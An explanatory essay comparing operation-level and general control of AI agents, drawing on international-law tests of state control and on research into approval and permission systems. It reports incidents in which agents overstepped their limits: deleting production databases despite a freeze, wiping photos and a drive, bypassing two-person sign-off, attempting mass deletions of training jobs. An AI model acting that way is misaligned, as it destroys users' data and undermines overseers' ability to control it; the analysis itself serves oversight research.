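# Operation-level control and general control of AI systems

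## What it means to say that someone controls an AI system

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. Governments, developers and the companies that use agents more or less agree that people should keep agents under control, but they do not all mean the same thing by "control".

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to deal with its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, updates the accounts, writes to suppliers and pays bills, taking several thousand actions a day. Staff approve a few dozen of these, mostly large payments, and nobody reviews the rest beforehand. The company wrote the agent's instructions, chose which accounts and tools it can reach, and can switch it off at any time. Does the company control the agent?

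One could say that a company doesn't control its AI agent, because nobody at the company decides most of what the agent does on a given day. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, for example, no person chose that payment and no rule determined it. One could also say that the company does control the agent, because it set the agent's aims and limits, can change both, and can shut the agent down. Similarly, people consider a finance director to be in control of the finance department even though the director doesn't sign every letter.

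Both answers are reasonable, because they concern different things. The "no" is about *operation-level control*, in which the controller determines, for each operation, whether and how the system carries it out, by instruction, approval or an enforced rule. The "yes" is about *general control*, in which the controller sets the system's aims and limits and can correct, stop or replace it, without deciding each operation. (International lawyers argue over a similar pair: "effective control", a test that the International Court of Justice set out in 1986, and "overall control", which the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal put forward as a rival in 1999.)

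An operation is a single act by the system that has an effect outside it, such as running a command, sending a message or making a payment. Paying an invoice is an operation, but working out which order the invoice matches is not. Limiting operations is not the same as deciding each one. If the bank refuses any payment from the company's agent above a set sum unless a member of staff approves it, the company decides what happens to each large payment. It limits the size of the smaller payments but does not decide which of them the agent makes or to whom.

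In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, at a time when the default settings required them to approve each action by hand. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of continuous work by the agent) compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interpreted this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and concluded that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

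That is the general-control answer, given by a company that sells the agent. The numbers support part of it, since they show that experienced users do step in, but not that they step in at the right moments. Data from Anthropic's public programming interface, through which other companies build on its models, are also consistent with this answer. People had some involvement in 87% of the agents' tool calls on the simplest tasks and in 67% on the most complex. Anthropic attributes this partly to step-by-step approval becoming less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, people have the least operation-level control over long and difficult tasks.

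### By whom, over what, in what respect

A claim about control needs to specify who controls what, and in what respect, because changing any of these can change whether the claim is true. "The company controls the agent" is incomplete because it doesn't specify in what respect the company controls the agent.

Several parties could be the controller. The developer trained the agent's underlying model and can retrain or withdraw it. The company deploys the agent, and the clerk who gives it a batch of invoices is its user. The public, through the state, can forbid automated payments altogether. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that one group may be in control of a situation in which another has lost it, and that losing control at a lower level does not necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a clerk who cannot halt a payment run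 that is going wrong has lost control of the agent, but the company still has control if its finance director can cut off the agent's access to the bank.

A claim that someone controls an AI also needs to specify what they control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model, which makes predictions or decisions, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other parts such as user interfaces and content filters. The company in the example controls much of the system but very little of the model. It can remove a tool in a minute, but it can undo a behavior the model learned in training only by asking the developer or buying a different model. Its control over the system may also be uneven. For example, it may tightly control who gets paid but only loosely control what the agent writes in its emails.

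Public statements about controlling AI tend to leave "control" undefined. In September 2026, twenty-two leaders and ministers, including the German chancellor and the president of the European Commission, signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It declares that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" but doesn't define any of those three terms. The signatories ask for testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. These measures concern the conduct of systems as a whole, so "control" probably means general control here, though the text doesn't state this.

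The British version is slightly more detailed. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) explains part of what this involves: AI should act as people wish, and people should watch it so that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". This is again general control, or close to it. It is unclear who "we" are. It could be the developer's engineers, the firm using the product or the government, which have very different powers to step in.

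Specifying whose control is meant can settle whether an AI system is out of control before anyone looks at the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss of control as systems coming to operate "outside of anyone's control". On that wording, an agent stolen and commanded by thieves has not escaped control, because the thieves control it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) explicitly adopts the developer's standpoint, defining loss of control as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system's behaviour. On that definition, the stolen agent might well count as out of control.

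Control is also easy to confuse with two related concepts, the first of which is alignment. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend. The supplier agent would be misaligned if it were instructed to keep the company's cash balance healthy and started paying everyone late. The company might still have control, because it might be able to notice the late payments and stop them. Uuk and colleagues hold that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, and that an unaligned one might still be controlled through sufficient safety measures. *Position* (2026) argues that alignment does not guarantee that people can constrain, interrupt, override or redirect a running agent. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Uuk and colleagues have perfect alignment in mind, while *Position* concerns existing agents that have had alignment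 or safety training but are not perfectly aligned.

Monitoring, the other concept closely related to control, means observing what a system does, during or after the act. People or other software can do it. If someone at a company reads through the previous day's payments every morning, the company is monitoring the agent that made them. This review does not stop those payments, though it may prompt someone to stop the next one.

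### How writers on AI use the word

Chin and colleagues reviewed the literature on loss of control and found that researchers often don't define control or specify what people lose when they lose it. Their examples include Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which has "the problem of control" in its subtitle, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), which sorts scenarios by how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt. Chin and colleagues propose their own definition, based on setting and achieving goals.

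Their finding comes from reading selected works, not from a count, and it has exceptions, which disagree with one another. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) defines control as operational: people or mechanisms exercise it before or during the act, to prevent a failure. It classes whatever happens afterwards, or belongs to policy and governance, as oversight. By this definition, the company's approvals, its payment ceiling and, presumably, the off switch are control. The morning review of payments and the board's policy on what the agent is for are oversight. General control includes both the policy and the off switch, so it spans the two categories.

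Uuk and colleagues draw the boundary elsewhere. They start from four types of control that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished in 2020. Under explicit control, the system follows direct orders. Under implicit control, it applies some common sense to them. Under what they call intention-based control, it works out what people probably want and does that. Under delegated control, it acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting to hear from them. Uuk and colleagues exclude explicit and delegated control, which they say raise separate problems. Explicit control is the type closest to operation-level control, so their main result, that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", concerns whether developers can predict and steer a system in general, not how often agents make unauthorised payments.

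Definitions of control also vary across older fields. Chin and colleagues cite a military definition, in which control is a commander's authority over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, and a management definition, in which it is the process by which managers ensure that the people they supervise carry out the intended strategies. Both sound like general control. In control engineering, the aim is to make an output behave in a desired way by manipulating an input, which is much closer to governing each thing a machine does. An engineer and a manager could therefore discuss the supplier agent without noticing at first that they meant different things by "control".

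Sometimes one definition covers both meanings. Manheim and Homewood quote the economist Edward Herman, who in 1981 defined control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Someone could cite "terminate" to argue that the company controls its agent, or "initiate" to argue that it does not, since the agent starts most of the payments itself.

The word "oversight" is ambiguous in much the same way. Stix and colleagues note that some definitions of loss of control refer to control and others to oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, divides oversight along much the same line as control. It describes a real-time layer, in which, for instance, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, and a systemic layer, in which developers monitor the system and intervene in it. These terms were already muddled in writing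 about human directors supervising human managers. A 2017 study of company boards by Cullen and Brennan, which Manheim and Homewood cite, found definitions that used "control", "monitoring" and "oversight" interchangeably.

### Why the choice matters

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) starts from the principle that people can be held responsible for what they control, and argues that AI can break this link by making and carrying out decisions without human intervention. Responsibility is hard to assign when an AI system does something that its user neither wanted nor expected, and that would have broken the rules if a person had done it. If the supplier agent pays a firm under sanctions, the company and the regulator would be relying on different notions of control. The company can truthfully say that it never decided on that payment, while the regulator can truthfully say that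 the company put the agent to work, set its limits and could have stopped it.

The two notions also call for different evidence. To establish operation-level control, the company would need to produce the instruction, approval or rule that determined each operation. To establish general control, it would need to show that the off switch works, that changing the agent's instructions changes what it does, and that the agent keeps within its limits when nobody is approving its steps. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. For example, a signed approval for every payment would not show that the off switch works. The difference matters most for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. If a safety case includes the claim that "the system remains under human control", the evidence needed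 depends on which kind of control is meant.

Operation-level control and general control fail differently. A single act can do damage while general control is intact. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have wiped out training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check caught the commands before they ran. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone had lost the power to shut the agent down. Without the check, people could still have shut it down a minute later, but the jobs would already have been gone.

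Operation-level control can also fail less visibly, when people keep approving operations but their approvals stop meaning anything. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, replacing one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell to about 5% among those who had already answered fifty or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for a product change, and the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had less to lose than in their own code. Even with a generous allowance for both facts, an approval is weak evidence that a person decided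 anything, though every such approval would look like control in the supplier company's records.

When someone says that an AI system is under control, we need to find out which kind of control the evidence shows and what would follow if people mistook it for the other kind. A board that hears "we can switch it off", which is a claim about general control, makes this mistake if it concludes that no unapproved payment leaves the company. An auditor who sees a complete file of approvals, which is evidence of operation-level control, makes it by concluding that the company could correct the agent if it had to.

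## Effective and overall control in international law

States often act through people who are not their officials. A government may arm rebels in a neighbouring country, or pay a militia to hold territory that its own army has officially left. If the rebels then murder prisoners, a court may have to decide whether the murders count as acts of the government that armed the rebels. In law, attribution means treating one party's act as another's for the purpose of responsibility. When the people involved are not officials, attribution depends largely on control, and since 1986 international judges have disagreed about what a state has to control. Some require control of the particular operations in which the crimes took place, while others accept control of the group as a whole.

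### Nicaragua and the contras

The dispute goes back to the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). Nicaragua had sued the United States over its support for the contras, who were fighting the government that took power after the Somoza regime fell in 1979. Nicaragua claimed that the United States had devised the contras' strategy and directed their tactics, and was therefore responsible for killings, torture and kidnappings by the contras. The United States refused to take part in this stage of the case, so the judges relied largely on Nicaragua's witnesses, congressional documents and press reports.

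The International Court of Justice found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main contra force, the FDN. According to press reports, the contras grew from 500 men in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983. Edgar Chamorro, a former FDN leader, stated in an affidavit that the CIA paid the FDN's directors, chose or approved its general staff and passed on intelligence about Nicaraguan troop movements. He also said that the CIA told the fighters in 1983 not to destroy farms and crops, and told them the opposite a year later. The Court accepted that American advisers had planned a number of operations, or had at least worked closely with the contras in planning them, but it was not satisfied that the United States had devised the strategy and tactics of all the contras' operations.

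One way Nicaragua could have won was to show that the contras were in a state of "complete dependence" on the United States, so that they were in effect an American organ and everything they did counted as an American act. The Court distinguished the control a state could exercise from the control it did exercise. A US House committee had concluded in 1983 that the contras were an independent force that the United States could control only by stopping its aid. The Court thought this showed how much potential control the aid created, but it found no clear evidence that the United States had used that potential in all fields. It also noted that the contras kept fighting after the authority for military aid ran out in October 1984. They had depended on the United States in the early years, but the evidence did not establish complete dependence.

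The other way was to tie the United States to the particular crimes, and Nicaragua failed here too. Under paragraph 115 of the judgment, neither "general control" over a highly dependent force nor even a "preponderant or decisive" part in financing, training and supplying the contras, selecting their targets and planning their operations would show that the United States had "directed or enforced" the killings and kidnappings. This was because members of the contras could well have committed such acts without American control. A fighter whom the CIA has paid, trained and sent to attack a village can still decide for himself to shoot a prisoner. Nicaragua therefore had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations occurred.

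The Court held that the contras were responsible for their own acts, but that the United States was still responsible for what it had done itself, including arming and training them. The judges also examined a CIA manual, given to the FDN in 1983, that advised "neutralizing" judges and officials. The House committee had found that most CIA officials learned of the manual from news reports, and that the agency lacked adequate command of the whole covert operation. The United States may therefore have had less control over its own part in the operation than Nicaragua supposed.

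### Tadić and the organised group

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, for crimes during the Bosnian war. Some of the charges could succeed only if the war was international. It appeared to be a civil war between the Bosnian government and Bosnian Serb forces, but it would be international if those forces were acting for the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, which by then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro. The law of war contained no test for whether forces were acting for a foreign state, so the appeals judges turned to the law of state responsibility, where they had to address the Nicaragua judgment.

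In *Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić* (1999), the ICTY Appeals Chamber declined to apply the effective control test to organised armed groups. It reasoned that a military unit or rebel band normally has a structure, a chain of command and a set of rules, and that its members usually conform to the group's standards and obey its head rather than act on their own (para. 120). A state that controls the group as a whole therefore controls its members through their commanders. A court does not need to find a state order behind each crime, only that the group is under the state's "overall control".

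Under paragraph 137, overall control requires a state to have "a role in organising, coordinating or planning the military actions" of a group, in addition to providing money, weapons and training. The state need not plan every operation, choose the targets or give instructions about any particular crime. Support alone does not amount to overall control. Several states gave bases and assistance to liberation movements such as the ANC and the PLO, and other states, including those fighting the movements, did not hold the supporting states responsible for the movements' actions.

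The ICTY judges supported this with an older rule that a state is responsible for its officials, including soldiers, even when they disobey orders. The Youmans case of 1926 concerned Mexican soldiers who had been ordered to protect a group of Americans from a mob but had joined in killing them. Mexico argued that the soldiers had broken their orders, but the claims commission still held it responsible. The commission reasoned that soldiers who loot or kill unlawfully are always disobeying some rule, so no state would ever be liable for them if disobedience were an excuse. The ICTY thought the same reasoning should apply to an organised group that a state controls.

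Single individuals and unorganised crowds fall under the stricter test because they have no chain of command through which general authority could shape what they do. Their acts count as the state's only if the state gave specific instructions for them or publicly approved them afterwards. When Iranian students stormed the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, their attack was not at first an act of Iran, because no Iranian authority had told them to carry it out. It became one when Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities endorsed the occupation. In the Nicaragua case, the Court attributed to the United States the acts of some Latin American operatives whom American personnel had paid and instructed.

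The judges also considered a situation that bears more closely on AI agents than the rest of the judgment does. In their example, a state hires a private detective to protect a foreign diplomat, and the detective seriously mistreats the diplomat while doing the job. In their view, the state would still be responsible even though nobody ordered the mistreatment, because it had asked the detective to do this job on its behalf.

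In Tadić's case, the trial and appeals judges accepted the same facts but reached different results because they applied different tests. The trial judges found that Yugoslavia did not have effective control of the Bosnian Serb forces, while the appeals judges required only overall control and found that it did have that. The facts included that Yugoslavia kept paying Bosnian Serb officers and that the units kept their old commanders. The appeals judges concluded that the Yugoslav and Bosnian Serb armies were not genuinely separate.

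In a later ruling, from 2001, ICTY appeals judges held that forces could choose their own means and tactics and still be under overall control, provided they took part in a common strategy with the controlling state. The ruling appears in *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, a digest by the IRMCT, which took over the tribunal's remaining work.

### Srebrenica and the Court's answer

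In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed about 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica. Bosnia had already sued Yugoslavia under the Genocide Convention. The International Court of Justice (2007) found that the massacre was genocide and then had to decide whether it was an act of the Yugoslav state.

The Court first considered whether the Bosnian Serbs were completely dependent on Yugoslavia. They could not have conducted their main military activities without Yugoslav support. But by 1995 their leaders had differed with the Yugoslav government over strategy, and the Court took this as evidence of a limited but real independence. This finding does not contradict the ICTY's findings of fact, which concerned 1992.

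The Court then applied Article 8 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, had completed in 2001. Under Article 8, what a person or group does counts as an act of the state if the state instructed, directed or controlled them in doing it. The Court held that this rule is part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, and interpreted it in line with its Nicaragua judgment. Bosnia therefore had to show instructions or effective control "in respect of each operation in which the alleged violations occurred". Bosnia objected that genocide consists of many separate acts, so the judges should assess control over the whole campaign. The Court refused to relax the test for one type of crime. It found that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided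 on the killings shortly before they began, without instructions from Belgrade.

Bosnia had also asked the Court to use the Tadić test. The Court refused on two grounds, set out in paragraphs 403 to 406. One was that the ICTY tried individuals, not states, and did not need to settle a general question of state responsibility in order to try Tadić. The Court said that overall control might well be suitable for deciding whether a war is international, but that it does not follow that the same test must decide whether a state is responsible for a particular crime committed during that war.

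The Court's other ground was the principle that a state is responsible only for its own conduct, meaning the conduct of people who act on its behalf. In the Court's view, the overall control test stretches the link between what a state's organs do and what the state is responsible for "almost to breaking point".

### Which test is better

Cassese replied within the year in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* (2007). He had been one of the five judges who decided the Tadić appeal, so he was defending his own work, but his criticism is serious. He argued that the Court's reasoning was circular. The Court had announced the effective control test in 1986 without citing any state practice or earlier decisions. The International Law Commission then relied on that judgment in drafting Article 8, and in 2007 the Court cited Article 8 as evidence that its test was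 customary law. Cassese accepted the argument that the two tests *may* differ as a matter of logic, but pointed out that nobody had shown that they do.

He also thought that Article 8 settles less than the Court assumed. "Instructions" and "direction" are fairly specific, since both involve telling someone to do something, but "control" is looser, and the Commission's commentary leaves it to be judged case by case.

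Cassese's positive argument is that courts had generally required specific instructions only for private individuals and had required less for armed groups. This is harder to accept in full. Cassese reports an objection by the lawyer Marko Milanović that the decisions Tadić relies on address other questions. In one, Iran had let revolutionary guards do the work of government. In another, the European Court of Human Rights was deciding whether Turkey had jurisdiction in northern Cyprus. Cassese answered that both courts still had to decide whose acts these were, and that neither required specific instructions. His answer seems right but incomplete. He conceded that the European court had inferred Turkey's control over the local authorities from its control over the *area*, and holding territory with many troops is different from helping a militia plan its campaign.

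The arguments about precedent reflect reasonable worries on both sides. Supporters of the stricter test do not want to blame a state for a crime it neither ordered nor chose, and supporters of the broader test do not want a state to fight through proxies and then disown them. Cassese tried to address both worries by treating individuals and groups differently. He argued that courts should demand proof of instructions for a private person who commits a crime abroad, because that person could easily claim to have been working for a government. When a state both supplies an organised group and helps to direct it, he thought it safe to presume that the state has a say in what the group does. He added that terrorist groups' dealings with governments are so secret that proving instructions for each attack would be virtually impossible.

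Vice-President Al-Khasawneh of the International Court of Justice shared the worry about proxies. In his dissent in the Bosnia case, he argued that the threshold for effective control was too high and would let states carry out criminal policies through surrogates. According to the dissent's headnote, which the Court published with the judgment, overall control is the better test when the state and the group share the crime as a common objective. This claim is narrower than the one in Tadić, because a court would have to find a shared criminal purpose as well as a role in planning.

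The best defence of the Court is that attribution is only one way a state can be responsible. The United States was held responsible for arming the contras, though not for their crimes. A state that knowingly helps another party commit genocide can be liable for complicity. States also have a separate duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide, which the Court found Serbia had breached. Under a strict attribution test, a state that did not order a crime therefore remains liable for what it did or failed to do. On this view, the Tadić test fills a smaller gap than its supporters suggest.

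Responsibility for complicity or for failing to prevent genocide does not fully substitute for responsibility for committing it. The complicity claim failed in the Bosnia case because Bosnia could not prove conclusively that Belgrade knew, when it supplied aid, that genocide was about to happen or under way. A finding that a state failed to prevent a genocide is also much less grave than a finding that it committed one.

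In *In Search of Lost Crime* (2025), Rowe proposes a compromise in which the Court would adopt overall control for armed conflict and keep effective control for everything else. Rowe argues that a state cannot realistically instruct every commander and fighter in a large armed group, so the instructions a court might insist on would not normally exist. He also expects a looser test to deter states from sponsoring such groups. He suggests that the Court is cautious partly because it depends on governments to bring cases and comply with its rulings, whereas a temporary tribunal can risk displeasing them.

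Rowe lists several bodies that have adopted overall control, among them the International Criminal Court and the Special Court for Sierra Leone. But those two used the test to decide whether a war was international, a use the International Court of Justice had said might be suitable. The 2020 commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross is better evidence, because it endorses overall control for attribution as well. Rowe also gives reasons to hope for a deterrent effect, but no case in which the choice of test changed what a government did. The argument from how armed groups work is stronger, and it does not depend on deterrence.

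### What carries over to AI systems

Effective control resembles operation-level control, except that a court examines only the operations that went wrong. If the supplier agent made one unlawful payment among several thousand, a judge applying the strict test would want to know who had instructed that payment, and would have no reason to ask about the rest. (Whether control of every operation would also give someone control of the whole is a separate question.)

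Overall control resembles general control, but it does not require the power to stop the group. The ICTY looked for a role in organising, coordinating or planning the group's actions, and a state could have had that role in a group it can no longer stop. The United States had helped plan contra operations, but the contras kept fighting after its military aid ended. A company that designed its agent's work but can no longer shut the agent down would be in a similar position. It might be responsible because of its role, but it would not have general control.

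The same episode shows that an off switch can fail. The House committee regarded ending aid as the only control the United States had, but ending aid did not stop the contras. A company that says it could cut off its agent's access to the bank is describing potential control, in the Court's terms. Such control is useful for safety only if the cut-off works and somebody would use it in time.

Judges apply both tests after harm has occurred, to decide who is responsible for it, whereas a safety engineer wants to know beforehand whether anyone can prevent it. Missing evidence therefore leads to different conclusions. When Bosnia failed to prove that Belgrade controlled the killings, the Court did not attribute them to Belgrade. In a safety review, a company's failure to prove that it controls its agent should count against the company, because the agent may be dangerous.

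The duty to prevent genocide is closer to what safety requires. It depends on a state's "capacity to influence effectively" the people likely to commit the crime, and it begins when the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. The match is only partial. A state must use all means reasonably available to it and cannot excuse inaction by showing that those means would have failed, whereas for an AI system the main thing to find out is whether the means would have worked. A state also breaches the duty only if genocide takes place, while a safety team should be just as interested in a harmful command that a filter happened to catch.

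The reasoning behind overall control transfers least well to AI agents. The ICTY could treat control of the group as control of its members because soldiers normally obey their commanders, but it is often in doubt whether an AI agent follows its instructions. A company might run a lead agent that assigns tasks to twenty others, in an arrangement that resembles a chain of command. Someone would still have to test whether the lead agent passes on the company's limits correctly and whether the other twenty do as they are told. If all of them run on the same model, they may also share the same faults, and the lead agent would then add less protection than a human officer would.

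The private detective is a better comparison for the supplier agent, because the company gave the agent a lawful task and the agent did something unlawful while carrying it out. On the ICTY's reasoning, assigning the task is enough to make the company responsible, even without a chain of command or an order to make the bad payment. This is only an analogy, since these rules are about states and a company's liability depends on other law. But it shows that a company can fairly be held responsible for an act over which it had no operation-level control. Holding the company responsible therefore does not mean that it could have prevented the act.

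Another reason to hesitate before borrowing the strict test is that an AI agent cannot pay compensation or stand trial. When the Court declined to attribute the contras' crimes to the United States, it added that the contras remained responsible for them. If the company answered only for payments it had specifically instructed, there might be nobody to answer for the others. The worry about proxies is therefore stronger for AI agents than it was for the contras. Because the company chose to deploy the agent, the worry about blaming the innocent is also somewhat weaker.

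These tests are mostly unnecessary for military AI used by a state's own forces. Under Article 4 of the Commission's articles, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, and an army is a state organ. If a soldier launches a drone whose software selects the wrong target, the launch is therefore an act of the state, and nobody has to show that the state controlled how the software selected the target. Article 8, in any case, covers "a person or group of persons", which does not naturally describe a weapon. Attribution establishes only whose act the strike was, not whether it was lawful or how much people must decide before an autonomous weapon fires.

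The tests become relevant again when a state gives such drones to a rebel group. Under either test, handing over the drones would not by itself make the rebels' strikes acts of the state. If the state also maintains the targeting software, sets the areas where the drones may fly and can disable them remotely, this could well amount to a role in coordinating or planning the group's operations under the Tadić test. Under the Nicaragua test, an unused power to disable the drones is only potential control, and a court would look for evidence that the state had directed the strike in question. It might find that evidence if the state's software had fixed the target in advance.

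## Controlling each operation

To prevent a harmful payment or deletion, a company needs control before the agent acts. A controller has operation-level control over a class of operations if, for every operation in that class, whether it happens depends on the controller's decision or on a rule the controller set and can enforce. Anyone who claims such control should name the class, such as payments above $10,000, because hardly anyone controls everything an agent does in this way.

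The important word in this definition is "depends". If a payment would have gone out whatever the manager said, the manager's approval only recorded it. The same test applies to rules. A rule that blocks payments to anyone outside the company's list of suppliers decides the outcome of every such payment. A rule that allows any payment under $500 decides much less, because the agent still chooses whom to pay and how much. A narrower permissive rule can decide more. For example, an agent has little left to choose if it must pay every invoice whose amount, supplier and bank account all match a purchase order, and may pay nothing else.

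Operation-level control comes in three forms. With an instruction, the controller tells the agent to carry out a particular operation, such as paying invoice 4417. With approval, the agent proposes an operation and waits for a yes or no. With an enforced permission, software outside the agent allows or blocks the operation according to the controller's rule. Many products combine them. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents help scientists run large computing jobs. By default, the agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, partly because such a write could change the agent's own permission settings. They must also ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

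An instruction alone is the weakest way to control an operation, because it does not stop the agent from doing something else. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes this case among 695 incidents from two public databases. In another, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's production database although its user had ordered a freeze on all changes. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent weighs a ban typed into a prompt against other requests.

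A ban gives operation-level control only if something other than the agent enforces it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems. Some rely on the agent to comply as best it can, others use a second AI model as a check, and twelve use ordinary code or the user's own decision.

### What the controller needs

All three forms require that whoever decides on an operation can see it, understands it, and decides in time, and that a refusal takes effect. Wang and colleagues describe incidents in which one of these conditions was not met. Their cases come from public reports, so they illustrate the failures but do not show how common they are.

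One user asked Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. A coding agent deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in roughly nine seconds. Even someone watching the screen would have struggled to read the command and react in time. At Amazon, changes to live systems normally needed two people to sign off, but the company's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access and could bypass that requirement. Nobody was in a position to refuse the change it made, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

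Understanding can fail even when the other conditions hold. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a software practitioner who had approved an action expecting one thing, but the agent did another.

Approval requires a person to see, understand and decide on a request when it is made. If a permission is enforced by software, the controller can do most of the thinking in advance, and the program can refuse to delete a database well within nine seconds. PocketOS lacked such a barrier because the agent used an access token that the company's hosting provider had issued for managing web domains, but that could also be used to delete production data.

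Some products give people little chance to make decisions during a task. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 agents, reports that browser agents offer few opportunities to intervene mid-task. Six of the 30 can start work when an email arrives or a database changes and can carry out the task with no human involvement. Their controllers have to rely on instructions and rules.

### When a human in the loop is a formality

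Manheim and Homewood, who class control as operational and place it before or during the act, also explain what this timing demands. Either someone has defined in advance what the system may do, or a person judges each case as it arises. A car's fuel injector works in the first way. It runs too fast for anyone to supervise, but engineers can specify its limits in full. Manheim and Homewood argue that this approach breaks down when the context changes or the system's scope of action is open, as it is for a general-purpose agent. Organisations then put a human in the loop, meaning that a person must take part before the system can act. (Their notion of control also covers shutdown procedures, so it is somewhat broader than operation-level control.)

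Manheim and Homewood give several reasons why the human's part may be a formality. The person may only have to approve what the computer has already worked out, in a process that nobody designed to respect the person's judgement. They call this a "veneer" of human oversight. Even in a better process, the reviewer can grow bored, lose skills through lack of practice or stop paying attention after too many alerts. The reviewer may also be unable to judge what is on the screen. Manheim and Homewood argue that real-time oversight of AI-written changes to complex software is not meaningful, because even the developers working on the software often do not understand the effects of those changes.

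This last claim goes a little too far. A developer who cannot trace every effect of a change can still recognise a command that wipes a database, and refusing it has some value. Manheim and Homewood do think human approval can work if people design the process for it. They say the organisation must explain why its arrangement is sufficient for the risk, and not merely state that there is a human in the loop.

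### Why control each operation at all

The best argument for operation-level control is that it can prevent irreparable harm. While clearing one project's cache, Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed, so only refusing the command before it ran would have saved them.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the design rule that irreversible actions, such as deleting files, sending emails or making purchases, always warrant approval, while reversible ones generally do not. The rule is sensible because it saves people's attention for the requests where a refusal matters most. But it is harder to apply than it looks, because someone can undo a deletion only if a backup exists and the same command does not delete that too.

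Operation-level control also ties each act to a person. If a manager approved the supplier agent's payment to a sanctioned firm, the company cannot claim that nobody decided on it, and an investigator can ask the manager what they knew. But the approval has to be genuine, because it would be unfair to blame a manager who could not tell where the money was going. In the Amazon case, the agent acted on an engineer's authority, so tracing the permissions would lead to someone who had not made the decision.

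### Approving the wrong thing

An approver controls an operation only under a description that they could have acted on. Suppose a manager who cannot program is asked to approve a script that will "update supplier records". The manager can refuse, so whether the script runs depends on the manager. But the manager would have given the same answer whether the script updated the records or deleted them. If the script deletes the records, the manager has operation-level control over running it but none over deleting the records, even though both describe the same event.

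Professionals have a milder version of this problem. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce.

Reading a request carefully does not help if the request leaves out what matters. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and then rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so the identical command can remove only files that the computer can regenerate in one project, but the source code and its entire history in another.

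Their solution, called Caper, runs each command in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) and records what changed. A separate AI model then reviews the record and either approves the command or has the system undo it. They tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command set off hidden damage. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1% of matching harmless tasks. They built that test themselves, but Caper also did best on a set of 682 tasks from other researchers, with harm in 6.7% of them, compared with at least 14.8% for other systems. The method suits files better than payments or emails. A message can't be undone once it is sent, so the sandbox has no outside network access.

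Rules can also describe an operation at the wrong level. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, almost half of the active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. A few of these rules allowed any command. A much larger share, 43%, allowed any use of a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. Someone who writes "allow Python" may not realize that they have approved any Python script the agent writes.

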